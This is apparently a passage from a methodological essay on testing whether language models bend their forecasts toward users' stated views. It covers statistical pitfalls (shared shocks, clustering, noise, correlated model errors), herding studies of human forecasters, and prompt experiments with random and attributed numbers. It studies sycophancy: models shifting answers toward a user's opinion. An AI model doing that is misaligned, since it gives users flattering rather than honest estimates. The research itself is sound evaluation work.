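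Both studies concern crowds. A single user probably makes more idiosyncratic mistakes, which lower the correlation between the user's errors and the model's. But these mistakes also increase σ_u, which lowers the correlation at which the model should stop giving the user's view any weight. If the user's errors are four times the size of the model's, that threshold is 0.25.

### One shock, many outcomes

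*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks, most of them in technology. When all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day, all three calls were "Buy" about 96 to 97% of the time. Between October 7 and November 20, 2026, the Nasdaq-100 fell 19.7% and Nvidia fell 47.1%. Buy calls made in early October on different stocks were all exposed to the same market decline, so scoring each one as a separate failure would count one event many times.

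The S statistic is partly protected against such shocks. Suppose that all the reports are honest and that unforeseen good news raises many outcomes, so the chance that an outcome falls below the report drops from 0.5 to, say, 0.3. Reports above the user's view then overshoot 30% of the time and reports below it 70%, so the average is still 0.5. Pierdzioch and colleagues give the example of a housing boom, in which a run of good surprises raises one of the two probabilities and lowers the other.

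This cancellation requires the shock to affect both groups equally. If the reports above the view mostly concern industries more exposed to the shock, their overshooting frequency might fall by 0.3 while the other group's rises by only 0.1. S would then be 0.4 for an honest model.

Pooling several periods can cause a false alarm even when each shock affects both groups equally. Suppose a tester collects 200 honest reports in each of two periods. Outcomes are surprisingly high in the first period and surprisingly low in the second, and each shock changes both groups' overshooting frequencies by 0.2. In the first period 80% of the reports happen to lie above the users' views, and in the second 20% do.

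| | Reports above the view | Share overshooting | Reports below the view | Share overshooting | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-shock period | 160 | 30% | 40 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Down-shock period | 40 | 70% | 160 | 30% | 0.50 |
| Both pooled | 200 | 38% | 200 | 38% | 0.38 |

S is 0.5 within each period, but the pooled figure is 0.38. Most reports above the view come from the period when outcomes were unexpectedly high, and most reports below it come from the period when outcomes were unexpectedly low, so few reports in either group overshoot. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.025, so the pooled S is almost five standard errors below 0.5 and looks like strong evidence of bending.

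An honest model can't predict which way a shock will go, so this pattern is a coincidence. The model was equally likely to have most of its reports on the other side of the users' views in each period, which would have made S 0.62. If the two shocks had gone in the same direction, S would have been 0.5. These coincidences average out over many periods. With only two periods, and each shock equally likely to go up or down, they give S a standard deviation of about 0.085, more than three times what the formula gives. Calculating S separately for each period and averaging the results removes the problem in this example.

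Shocks can also hide bending. If the users' views happen to be above the model's control answers when outcomes are unexpectedly high, and below them when outcomes are unexpectedly low, the users look better informed than they are. The estimate of w* is then too high, so the estimated excess weight is too low. The estimate of w, the weight the model actually gave the users' views, is unaffected because it compares two answers and doesn't use the outcome.

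### How much a clustered sample is worth

Suppose a test has 500 questions in ten groups of 50, each group covering one period. Within a group, the errors have a correlation of 0.1, which is small enough to be easy to overlook in a scatter plot. All the users' views within a group are also the same, perhaps because users were generally optimistic that month. The number of independent questions to which one group corresponds is

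N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 8.5

N is the number of questions in the group, and ρ is now the correlation between their errors. The 500 questions in ten groups therefore provide about as much information as 85 independent questions. The true standard error is almost two and a half times the one calculated by treating all 500 as independent.

The loss of information depends on how similar the stated views are within each group. In a regression of the errors on the stated views, the error correlation of 0.1 should be multiplied by the within-group correlation between the views. If the correlation between the views is 0.5, the 500 questions carry about as much information as 145 independent ones. If the tester draws the stated view at random, separately for each question, that correlation is zero and no information is lost.

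This problem is hard to avoid with language models because the outcomes must come after the model's training data ends, which often leaves a short window. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) used 113 questions that resolved between May and July 2025. Lee and colleagues collected 750 forecasts per model in each of two conditions, but these came from 150 markets, each sampled at five dates, so the five forecasts for each market share one outcome.

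The usual remedy is to calculate standard errors from the variation between groups. With ten groups, these standard errors are rough because they estimate a spread from ten numbers. Calculating a separate slope for each group also helps, because it shows whether the overall slope is positive only because of one unusual month.

The tester also has to decide how to group the questions. Questions that resolve in the same month may share a shock, but questions about the same company may also share one, even if they resolve a year apart. If the grouping is too fine, some errors in different groups will still be correlated, and the results will look more certain than they are.

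### What period effects can repair

Another remedy is to give each period its own intercept, called a period effect, in the regression. The regression then compares questions only with other questions from the same period. If a shock raised every outcome in March by three points, March's intercept absorbs that increase.

A period effect doesn't fully absorb a shock that affects questions differently. For example, a jump in oil prices may raise inflation everywhere but hurt growth in oil-importing countries and help it in oil-exporting ones. McElroy and Sheng, in *Augmented Information Rigidity Test*, address this in panel data, where many forecasters each make forecasts over many periods. They add the period's average error and average predictor to the regression as proxies for the unseen shock, and let the effect of these averages vary by forecaster.

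McElroy and Sheng tested the method on simulated data with 50 forecasters, 100 periods and a true slope of zero. When a strong hidden shock affected both the errors and the predictor, an ordinary pooled regression gave an average slope of 0.46 and rejected the true value essentially every time. The augmented regression had almost no bias and rejected the true value 5.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

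In another simulation, the shock affected the errors but the predictor was independent across forecasters. The ordinary regression was then unbiased, and its false alarm rate stayed near 5%. A tester who draws users' numbers at random is in a similar position. The correction still removed some of the scatter, which raised the chance of detecting a true slope of 0.05 from 44% to 73%.

The method can also create a pattern of its own. McElroy and Sheng applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2016, regressing forecast errors on how much each forecaster had just revised the forecast. The ordinary pooled slopes were mixed in sign. After they added the period averages, every slope was negative, between −0.24 and −0.56, which they interpret as overreaction to news.

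But everyone in the survey predicts the same outcome in a given quarter, so subtracting the quarter's average error also removes the outcome. An above-average forecast then has a below-average error, whatever the outcome. Forecasters with above-average forecasts also tend to have made above-average revisions. If forecasters disagree as much after revising as before, this arithmetic alone gives a slope of about −0.5, even if they are all rational. The negative slopes may therefore come more from the method than from overreaction.

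A test of language models can have the same problem. Suppose ten models answer each question after seeing the same user's number, and the tester adds an intercept for every question. Within a question, the outcome and the user's number are constant, so a report one point higher makes the error one point lower and the gap one point higher. The regression of errors on gaps then has a slope of exactly −1, regardless of how the user's number affected the reports. A regression with period effects is informative only if each period contains many different outcomes.

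### Giving the same question opposite views

The tester can remove the effect of a shock, even one that affects questions unevenly, by asking the same question in two separate conversations, with a high number from the user in one and a low number in the other. In the earlier turnout example, the model reported 64 when the user said 80 and 56 when the user said 40. If an unexpected event raises turnout to 75, the errors are 11 and 19 instead of −4 and 4. The errors still differ by 8 points and the users' numbers by 40, so the estimate of λ is still 0.2.

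The shock cancels because both answers are scored against the same outcome. It doesn't matter how strongly the event affected this question or whether it affected others, and the tester doesn't need to decide which questions to group together.

Like other tests that use made-up numbers, the pair can't show how much weight the model should give real users' views. Measuring that requires real outcomes, which are again exposed to shared shocks.

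### Why agreement between models is weak replication

If one model's answers appear to be pulled toward users' stated views, a natural next step is to test other models. But models from different companies may make the same mistakes on the same questions, so finding the pull in five models from five companies may be weaker evidence than it looks.

Spiro gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Some models may have seen the answers in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without 154 questions suspected of this, and the average correlation barely changed. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". Three forecasters with an average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, according to the formula for clustered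 questions with models in place of questions.

Copies of a single model are equivalent to even fewer independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated a betting market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose between a true and a false answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies to hardly more. Across four different model families the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten models equivalent to about 2.2.

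Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, show how this can happen without any contact between the copies. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. A model's average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors, and the errors that remained after subtracting it were unrelated across repeated answers. Repeating the question doesn't remove the average error, so thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Different models also tended to have similar average errors, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 after they adjusted for a general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

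*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey, covering more than 350 models. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Choosing the best model from each company therefore may not provide much independence.

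Smaller studies of other tasks also found correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judging the same items were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models deciding how betting markets should resolve.

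Models' errors may be more correlated on the questions that forecast-error tests need, which are those whose outcomes the models could not have seen in training. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket to four Claude and two Qwen models. The average correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions resolved by the end of 2024, which the Claude models could have seen in training, and 0.62 on questions resolved after June 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the Claude models converging on the same cautious predictions.

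Some models add variety. Aitchison and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar predictions, while Grok 4 differed more. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy among the five models they tested, but removing it worsened their best combination more than removing any other model.

#### The choice of baseline

These figures don't all measure the same thing, and some would be high even for models with no mistake in common. Spiro defines the error as the probability minus the outcome, so the outcome is part of both models' errors. Suppose two models forecast the same coin tosses and answer 50% give or take 10 points, varying independently of each other. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro contrasts the average of 0.77 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison means little unless the people answered the same kind of question.

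In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the two multiple-choice datasets that Kim and colleagues had used, with a baseline that allowed some questions to be harder than others. Much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Two models may therefore agree in part because both fail on hard questions.

The result also depended on which models they included. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, because the method treated any question they all missed as a hard one. The similarity reappeared when they added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly. Jo and colleagues also prove that a complicated enough baseline can fully explain any pattern of agreement. Judging whether models agree "too much" therefore requires specifying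 how much agreement to expect.

A tester who only needs a standard error can mostly avoid this dispute, because models that miss the same question have related results whether the cause is a difficult question, an unforeseeable outcome or a shared misconception. Suppose the tester attaches the same random numbers to the same questions for five models and estimates each model's slope with a standard error of 0.05. If the models' errors were independent, the average slope would have a standard error of 0.022. With a correlation of 0.77, it is 0.045, only slightly below the 0.05 for a single model.

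The tester can recover most of that loss by drawing a new set of random numbers for each model. Two models may still miss the same question by the same amount, but one model's user may have stated a high number and the other's a low one, so the shared error no longer consistently shifts both slopes in the same direction.

Separate draws make the estimates for these five models more precise, but they don't make the five a varied sample of possible models. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tülu 3 before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. The correlation between the errors of copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to training on human preferences. If five companies use similar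 preference data, their models could all be pulled toward the user's view for the same reason, and finding that pull in all five would be weak evidence about a model trained in another way.

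## What the tests found in the records of human forecasters

Human forecasters can gain by staying near the consensus, because an error that everyone made does little damage to one person's reputation. They can also gain by departing from it, because clients notice whoever was right when the others were wrong. Most recent studies of forecast errors conclude that forecasters depart from the consensus. But random variation in the forecasts could produce the same result, and language models' answers also vary at random.

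### Analysts who overshoot the consensus

Bernhardt and colleagues applied their test to earnings forecasts by professional stock analysts. They designed it to withstand five complications that can make honest analysts look biased. Analysts share much of their information, so their forecasts cluster even if they don't imitate each other. An unforeseen shock can hit a whole industry and push many errors in the same direction. News keeps arriving during the forecasting cycle, so an analyst who publishes late knows things that the earlier forecasts in the consensus don't reflect. The earnings figure in the researcher's database may differ from the one the analysts were predicting, for instance if only one of the two figures includes a one-off cost. And analysts as a group may be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

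The tests found that analysts' forecasts were biased away from the consensus, in the direction of their private information. If the consensus was $1.00 a share and an analyst had reason to expect $1.04, the published forecast might be $1.08.

*Do German security analysts herd?* (2009) applies the same method to German analysts and reaches the same conclusion. About 60% of the forecasts were above both the consensus and the actual earnings, or below both, compared with the roughly 50% expected if forecasts were honest.

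Pierdzioch and colleagues applied the test to forecasts of housing starts, the number of homes on which builders begin work. They used more than 20,000 forecasts, made over about two decades by 37 forecasters in Canada, 41 in Japan and 64 in the United States. S was significantly above 0.5 in all three countries, for both current-year and next-year forecasts. The forecasts often differed widely. In February 2008, during the US housing crisis, forecasts of US starts ranged from 0.59 million to 1.3 million. In Canada and the United States, stronger anti-herding was associated with lower accuracy.

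Other methods can lead to the opposite conclusion. Huang and colleagues estimated each analyst's tendency to herd with a method that accounts for overlapping information. They found that more than 60% of analysts herded toward the consensus, and that adjusting for this made the forecasts less biased.

Clements lists 20 earlier studies of economic and business forecasters, whose findings changed over time. Six of the seven studies published up to 2003 report some form of herding, while all seven published from 2010 to 2013 report anti-herding. Several of the later studies used the Bernhardt test, so the change may be due more to the choice of test than to the forecasters.

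### Private information and noise

Clements asked what the tests would find if forecasters paid no attention to each other at all. In the model, each forecaster combines two sources. One is the prediction p that anyone could make from published data, and the other is a private signal s about the outcome. The forecast is

f = (1 − k)p + ks + v

The weight k depends on how accurate the two sources are, just as the weight a user's view deserves does when errors are independent. The last term, v, is noise. Suppose published data point to inflation of 2%, the private signal points to 3%, and the two are equally reliable. The best estimate is then 2.5%, and noise of 0.3 points raises the forecast to 2.8%.

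Private information and noise both make forecasters disagree, but only noise makes their errors predictable. If forecasters use private signals correctly, their errors are uncorrelated with their forecasts. Noise that raises a forecast doesn't raise the outcome, so high forecasts tend to be too high. The covariance between the error and the forecast is −σ_v², where σ_v² is the variance of the noise.

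Clements counts as noise anything in a forecast that doesn't improve its accuracy, as measured by squared errors. Typing mistakes count, but forecasters also add noise when they give a private signal too much weight, pull every forecast toward a personal view of long-run growth, use a poor statistical model, or deliberately forecast high because they would rather predict too much inflation than too little. Clements doubts that economists have much private information about inflation or national output, which would mean that most of their disagreement is noise.

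### One cause, two opposite verdicts

Clements examined three kinds of test. The *error test* regresses forecast errors on gaps from the previous survey's consensus, and a negative slope means anti-herding.

The *revision test* checks whether a forecaster who was above the consensus last quarter lowers the forecast this quarter. It doesn't use outcomes. An efficient forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, so the slope from regressing the revision on the forecaster's earlier gap from the consensus should be zero. A negative slope means forecasters move back toward the consensus, which researchers interpret as herding.

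The *imitation test*, adapted from work by Gallo, Granger and Jeon, predicts a forecaster's new forecast from their previous one and the earlier consensus. In the original version, any weight on the consensus is a sign of imitation, but it counts as herding only if the two weights also add up to less than one.

Noise alone gives the error test and the revision test the same slope:

−σ_v² / (variance of the gap)

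Suppose that a forecaster never looks at the consensus and that noise accounts for half the variance of the gaps. The forecaster predicts inflation of 3.0% when the consensus is 2.4%, so the gap is 0.6 points. On average, half of that gap is noise and the forecaster's best estimate is 2.7%. The outcome is therefore 2.7% on average, 0.3 points below the forecast. The error test has a slope of −0.5, and the tester diagnoses anti-herding. The next forecast will also be 2.7% on average, because its new noise is as likely to be negative as positive. The forecaster has moved 0.3 points back toward the consensus, so the revision test also has a slope of −0.5, but from this test the tester diagnoses herding.

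The problem affects only part of the imitation test. If a forecaster's forecast last quarter was noisy, a mixture of that forecast and the consensus predicts the new forecast better than the old one does alone. The consensus then gets a positive weight, which looks like imitation. But the two weights still add up to one, so Clements recommends checking whether they do and ignoring the weight on the consensus.

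### Forecasters who knew less than the tester assumed

All three tests also give misleading results if the tester overestimates what the forecasters knew. The usual mistake is to measure each forecast's distance from the current consensus, which the forecasters couldn't have seen because they all submitted their forecasts at the same time. Pierdzioch and colleagues acknowledge that their test of housing forecasters may have this problem.

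In Clements's model, forecasters who submit simultaneously share the published data, and their private signals are right on average. If one forecaster is a point above the average of the others, the difference must come from a quirk in that forecaster's signal or from noise. Neither helps predict the outcome, so the outcome is on average a point below that forecast. The error test has a slope of −1, and so does the revision test, with or without noise. In the manuscript, Clements at one point describes the −1 in the error test as herding, but by the paper's definition a negative slope there means anti-herding.

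These forecasters did nothing wrong. Had they seen the others' numbers, they would have moved toward them.

Using an older consensus usually fixes this, but not always. In one theory that Clements considers, forecasters never learn the true past values of the series and see only imprecise signals of them. The consensus pools many of these signals, so even last quarter's consensus would help a forecaster. Forecasters who ignore it then appear to herd in the revision test and to anti-herd in the error test. The sum of the weights in the imitation test is also unreliable under this theory. In another theory, some forecasters update only occasionally, and a similar problem arises for those who haven't updated recently.

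### The US survey

Clements then ran the tests separately on each person's inflation and output forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. About 150 people had made at least ten forecasts at a given horizon. The table shows the range of results across horizons, with gaps measured from the earlier consensus.

| Result | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Revision test finds herding | 57–67% | 34–59% |
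| Error test finds anti-herding | 58–66% | 30–58% |
| S above 0.5 | 82–85% | 71–80% |
| Weights in the imitation test don't sum to one | 17–18% | 13–20% |

Roughly half of these economists appear to herd in the revision test, and roughly half appear to anti-herd in the error test. Hardly any show anti-herding in the revision test or herding in the error test. It is hard to think of a motive that would produce both results, but noise would produce exactly this combination. Requiring 30 forecasts per person instead of ten changed little. Clements concludes that the evidence for either kind of behavior is "far from compelling".

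The last row of the table fits less well. The tests use a 5% threshold, so chance alone should produce rejections in about 5% of them, but the actual share is three or four times that in most cases. Some forecasters may be responding to the consensus, or they may be working from imprecise signals of past data, which Clements also considers consistent with the results.

### Exchange rates

Allayioti and Garratt repeated the exercise on monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar, mostly made by investment banks. Using the revision test, they found herding in 86% of cases with the current consensus and 44% with a lagged consensus. (These figures are from their introduction, but their results section gives 89% and 46%.) So about half of the apparent herding depended on assuming that forecasters had seen each other's current forecasts.

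By contrast, the error test found anti-herding more often than herding. It found neither in about half of the cases. Allayioti and Garratt report in their text that 31% of cases showed anti-herding and 18% showed herding, but the results they list for each currency and horizon average about 50% anti-herding and 2% herding. The anti-herding share rose with the horizon, from about 34% at one month to 60% at six months. S was above 0.5 for about 77% of forecasters.

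Allayioti and Garratt attribute much of the disagreement between forecasters to noise and differing views, but they also take the possibility of deliberate anti-herding seriously. They argue that currency strategists compete for attention and gain little from repeating the consensus. They dismiss the herding result from the revision test as largely an artifact of the kind Clements described, but treat the error test as more robust. They seem to trust the error test too much, because the noise that creates false herding in the revision test also creates false anti-herding in the error test.

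In their own data, the forecasts seem to have contained a lot of noise. At the one-month horizon, nearly every forecaster had larger errors than a forecast of no change would have had. The fitted slopes of actual currency movements on predicted ones were mostly close to zero. We would expect forecasts this weakly related to outcomes to overshoot the consensus whether or not the forecasters want to stand out.

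### Evidence that some of the distortion is deliberate

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, make a stronger case for strategic behavior by separating public news from private news. A forecaster who wants to stand out should give too little weight to what everyone knows and too much to what only that forecaster knows. To test for this, Gemmi and Valchev regress each forecast error on the forecaster's latest revision and on a piece of news that all forecasters had received, usually the previous survey's consensus.

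Forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters overreacted to new information in general but underreacted to public information. A general habit of overreacting to news can't explain both results. The survey is anonymous, but Gemmi and Valchev present evidence that participants submit the same forecasts they publish under their own names elsewhere, so a wish to show off could still affect their answers.

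On the same test, forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff showed neither overreaction nor underreaction. The Fed makes these forecasts for internal use and releases them only after five years, so the staff have little reason to distinguish themselves from competitors. In another comparison, survey participants underreacted more to the previous consensus than to official data on the variable they were predicting. This fits the strategic account, since only the consensus shows what rivals think.

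Noise could still explain part of the pattern. Suppose a forecaster gives public news the correct weight but adds noise. If the news was very good and the forecaster raised the forecast only slightly, the noise was probably negative, and the outcome will tend to exceed the forecast. The regression would then show underreaction to public news even though the forecaster weighed it correctly. The comparison with the Fed helps here, but a large staff's forecast is probably also less noisy than one bank's.

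If Gemmi and Valchev's estimates are right, forecasters' true beliefs differ from each other by 20 to 80% less than their published forecasts do. Each forecaster puts too much weight on private information, which makes the individual forecast worse. But it also makes the consensus 30 to 100% more precise, by their estimate, because the private errors cancel in the average and the useful information remains.

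Taipliadis (2024), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, finds a similar imbalance but explains it differently. The paper studies stock analysts' forecasts of company revenues, which analysts can revise on any day. When news justified a revision of 1%, analysts' revisions were typically 0.03 percentage points too small if the news was public and 0.08 percentage points too large if it was private. Taipliadis attributes this to a sincere mistake in which information feels more valuable to analysts when it is exclusive.

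A pattern found in old data may be a coincidence, so Taipliadis also tried to predict errors in later forecasts that the estimates hadn't used. The size of the revision alone predicted these errors poorly. Splitting the revision into responses to public news, responses to private news and corrections of earlier forecasts predicted them much better. This makes it less likely that the bias is a coincidence, but it doesn't settle whether analysts exaggerate on purpose.

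### What noise does to a test of a language model

With the user's number in the prompt, the tester knows what the model was shown, but noise remains a problem. A model that answers the same turnout question several times, in separate conversations, might say 61, 66 and 63. To allow for this, we add noise to the formula for bending:

r = (1 − λ)b + λu + v

The noise raises the gap and lowers the forecast error by the same amount:

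r − u = (1 − λ)(b − u) + v

y − r = λ(b − u) + e − v

Bending makes the gap and the error rise together, while noise makes one rise as the other falls. If V is the variance of b − u across questions, the slope from regressing the error on the gap is

[λ(1 − λ)V − σ_v²] / [(1 − λ)²V + σ_v²]

If V = 100, so that the model's beliefs typically differ from users' numbers by about 10 points, and bending is 0.2, the slope is (16 − σ_v²) / (64 + σ_v²). Without noise, the slope is 0.25, as before. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the slope is zero and the test doesn't detect the bending. At 6 points, the slope is −0.20, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model exaggerates its disagreements with users, when it actually bends toward them.

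An honest model has the same problem. With λ = 0 and noise of 4 points, its slope is −0.14. S has this problem too. If the beliefs, surprises and noise all follow bell curves, and outcomes typically differ from the model's belief by 10 points, the honest model's S is about 0.54. For the model with bending of 0.2, S is exactly 0.50.

Testers of human forecasters can do little about this noise, because an economist makes one forecast per survey. But a tester can ask a language model the same question any number of times, and averaging n independent answers divides the variance of the noise by n. The table gives the slope when bending is 0.2. That slope should be 0.25.

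| Standard deviation of noise | One answer | Average of 4 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 4 points | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 6 points | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Each answer must come from a new conversation with the same prompt, because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them. The sixteen answers to a question share one outcome, so the tester should enter their average as a single observation. Entering them separately would bring back the noise that averaging reduces and make the standard errors too small.

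Two answers per question, r₁ and r₂, can be enough if the tester uses them separately. The noise in r₁ is unrelated to the noise in r₂, so the covariance between the first answer's error, y − r₁, and the second answer's gap, r₂ − u, contains no noise term. In the example, this covariance is 16, and the covariance between the two gaps, r₁ − u and r₂ − u, is 64. Dividing 16 by 64 gives 0.25, the correct slope, however noisy the answers are. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. It is less precise than a regression on averages of many answers, but it removes the bias entirely.

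Using the report and the stated view as separate predictors helps to distinguish bending from hedging, but it solves the noise problem only in a special case. If users' numbers are unrelated to the model's beliefs and as spread out as those beliefs, noise of 4 points changes both coefficients, but the formula −γ/(1 + β) still gives 0.2. Real users tend to agree with the model more than that. If their numbers have a correlation of 0.5 with its beliefs, the formula gives only 0.07.

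Noise in a single control answer can also make the model seem pulled toward the user when a tester estimates w, the weight the model gave the user's view. If the control answer happens to be too high, the report will probably be lower, and the user's number is also more likely to be below the control answer, so the model seems to have moved toward the user. With noise of 4 points and a typical distance of 10 points between the control answer and the user's number, a model that ignores the user appears to give the user's view a weight of 0.14. To reduce this error, besides averaging several control answers, the tester can use one control answer to measure the change in the model's answer and another to measure the distance to the user's number.

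Repeated sampling can't remove an error that the model makes every time. A model may misread a question, or rely on a misleading figure from its training data, and give an answer that is 4 points too high in all sixteen conversations. Turning off the randomness in the model's output doesn't help, because the model then repeats one answer with whatever error it contains. Suppose half of the noise variance of 16 changes from answer to answer and the other half is fixed for each question. The slope is then 0.10 after averaging 16 answers, and 0.11 when two answers are kept apart.

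We don't know how large this fixed part usually is. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured recurring errors, but these include ordinary ignorance of the answer, which wouldn't bias the test, and their data can't separate it from errors that would. Drawing the users' numbers at random avoids this problem too.

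## Experiments that change the view stated in the prompt

A tester can present a number in the prompt as the user's view, attribute it to someone else, replace it with the opposite view, or leave it out. Researchers call each version of the prompt an *arm* of the experiment. The model answers the same question in a separate conversation for each arm, and the difference between its answers in two arms is the effect of whatever the tester changed.

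Suppose the question is again about turnout, and the model's answers average out as follows:

| Added to the question | Average report |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| The user expects 80 | 66 |
| The user expects 40 | 54 |
| A stranger expects 80 | 64 |
| A random number generator produced 80 | 61 |

When the prompt gave 80 as the user's view, the model's answer rose by 6 points. A random 80 raised it by 1 point, so that part of the effect doesn't require an opinion. Attributing the 80 to a stranger added 3 more points, and the remaining 2 appeared only when the opinion was the user's. The arm with 40 checks that the model responds to the content of the view. If 40 had also raised the answer, the cause might have been the longer prompt or the mere presence of an opinion.

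The user's view therefore received a weight of 6/20, or 0.3. Apart from noise, comparing the arms measures this influence exactly, without outcome data. It doesn't measure the excess weight.

Most published experiments use multiple-choice questions and count how often the model switches to the suggested answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain why such counts can mislead. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 5%, or odds of 16 to 1. A more certain model gives them 97% and 0.5%, or 194 to 1. If the user's claim divides both odds by 20, only the less certain model switches. Training a model to be an assistant tends to make it more certain, so the finished assistant may switch less often than the model it was trained from, even if the user's claim shifts its odds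 by the same factor.

### Numbers that nobody vouches for

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward numbers they have just seen, even irrelevant ones. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeats Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment on six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. The model reads that a roulette wheel landed on either 10 or 65. It must then answer whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries is larger or smaller than that number, and give its best guess of the percentage.

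Valencia-Clavijo avoided sampling noise by reading off the probability that the model gave to each answer from 0% to 100%, instead of collecting answers. The original experiment may have been in the models' training data, so the main results come from other questions, such as the share of French-speaking countries, and from other pairs of numbers. The average of the distribution mostly moved toward the number on the wheel, by amounts that varied a good deal between models. The wheel's number isn't evidence about the answer or a person's opinion, so updating and flattery can't explain these shifts.

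Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models identical numbers with different labels. For each of 50 factual quantities, the high number was 1.5 times the true value and the low number was the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the number to an unrelated random number generator, and others to a "reliable reference source". Jhang measured the effect as

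ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

This is the weight on the stated number, measured on a logarithmic scale. It is 0 if the stated number doesn't affect the estimates and 1 if the estimates differ by the same factor as the stated numbers, which is always 2.25.

When the prompt contained a random number, Qwen3 8B had an index of about 0.95, so its estimate was more than twice as large after the high number as after the low one. gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, a difference of about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also moved little. If Qwen3 8B adopted a user's number, that would be weak evidence of deference, because it nearly adopts random numbers too. Anchoring could not explain a large shift toward a user's number in gpt-oss-120b.

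The stronger models may show some of this resistance because they can already give the correct answers. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already give so many of the true values that Jhang dropped their anchoring results from the formal tests. Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question in advance, so a tester should include a random-number arm on the forecasting questions. The arms should also use the same answer format. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index for random numbers fell to 0.34 in Qwen3 8B but rose to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b.

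Comparing the two labels shows whether the stated source of a number affects a model's answers, but not whether that effect makes them more accurate. The "reliable" source in this experiment was always wrong by a factor of 1.5, and as Jhang notes, a model that can already give the true value can reasonably ignore both labels.

### Claims from sources other than the user

If sycophancy is an attempt to win the user's approval, a wrong claim should sway the model because the user made it. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two frontier models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). They selected questions that the model answered correctly on its own from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. They chose the wrong answer that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated most likely,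 so that it would be plausible.

The sentence attributed the answer to the user, an expert, a reference work, several sources that agreed, or a neutral third party such as a friend. In another arm, the model used a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

The models adopted wrong answers from every type of source, but far more often from experts and reference works than from users, and more often from users than from neutral third parties. The lookup tool was especially persuasive. Most models accepted its answer nearly as often when the user merely reported it, so the effect came mainly from the lookup result's value as evidence and only partly from its coming directly from the tool.

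Shapira and colleagues also described a source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose, as they should if they treat a claim as evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much it should matter. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. If a source that errs is equally likely to name any of the nine wrong ones, its endorsement multiplies the odds of the named answer against any other by

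accuracy / [(1 − accuracy) / 9]

This multiplier is 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 9 for one at 50%, and 81 for one at 90%. The multipliers are smaller if mistaken sources tend to choose the same tempting option. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 90% probability and the suggested one 5%, which is odds of 18 to 1 for its own. The 90% source changes the odds to 4.5 to 1 for the suggestion, so the model should switch. Every such switch in the experiment was a mistake because every claim was false, but the model had no information indicating that. By themselves, the arms therefore show that models follow sources, but not that they follow them too much.

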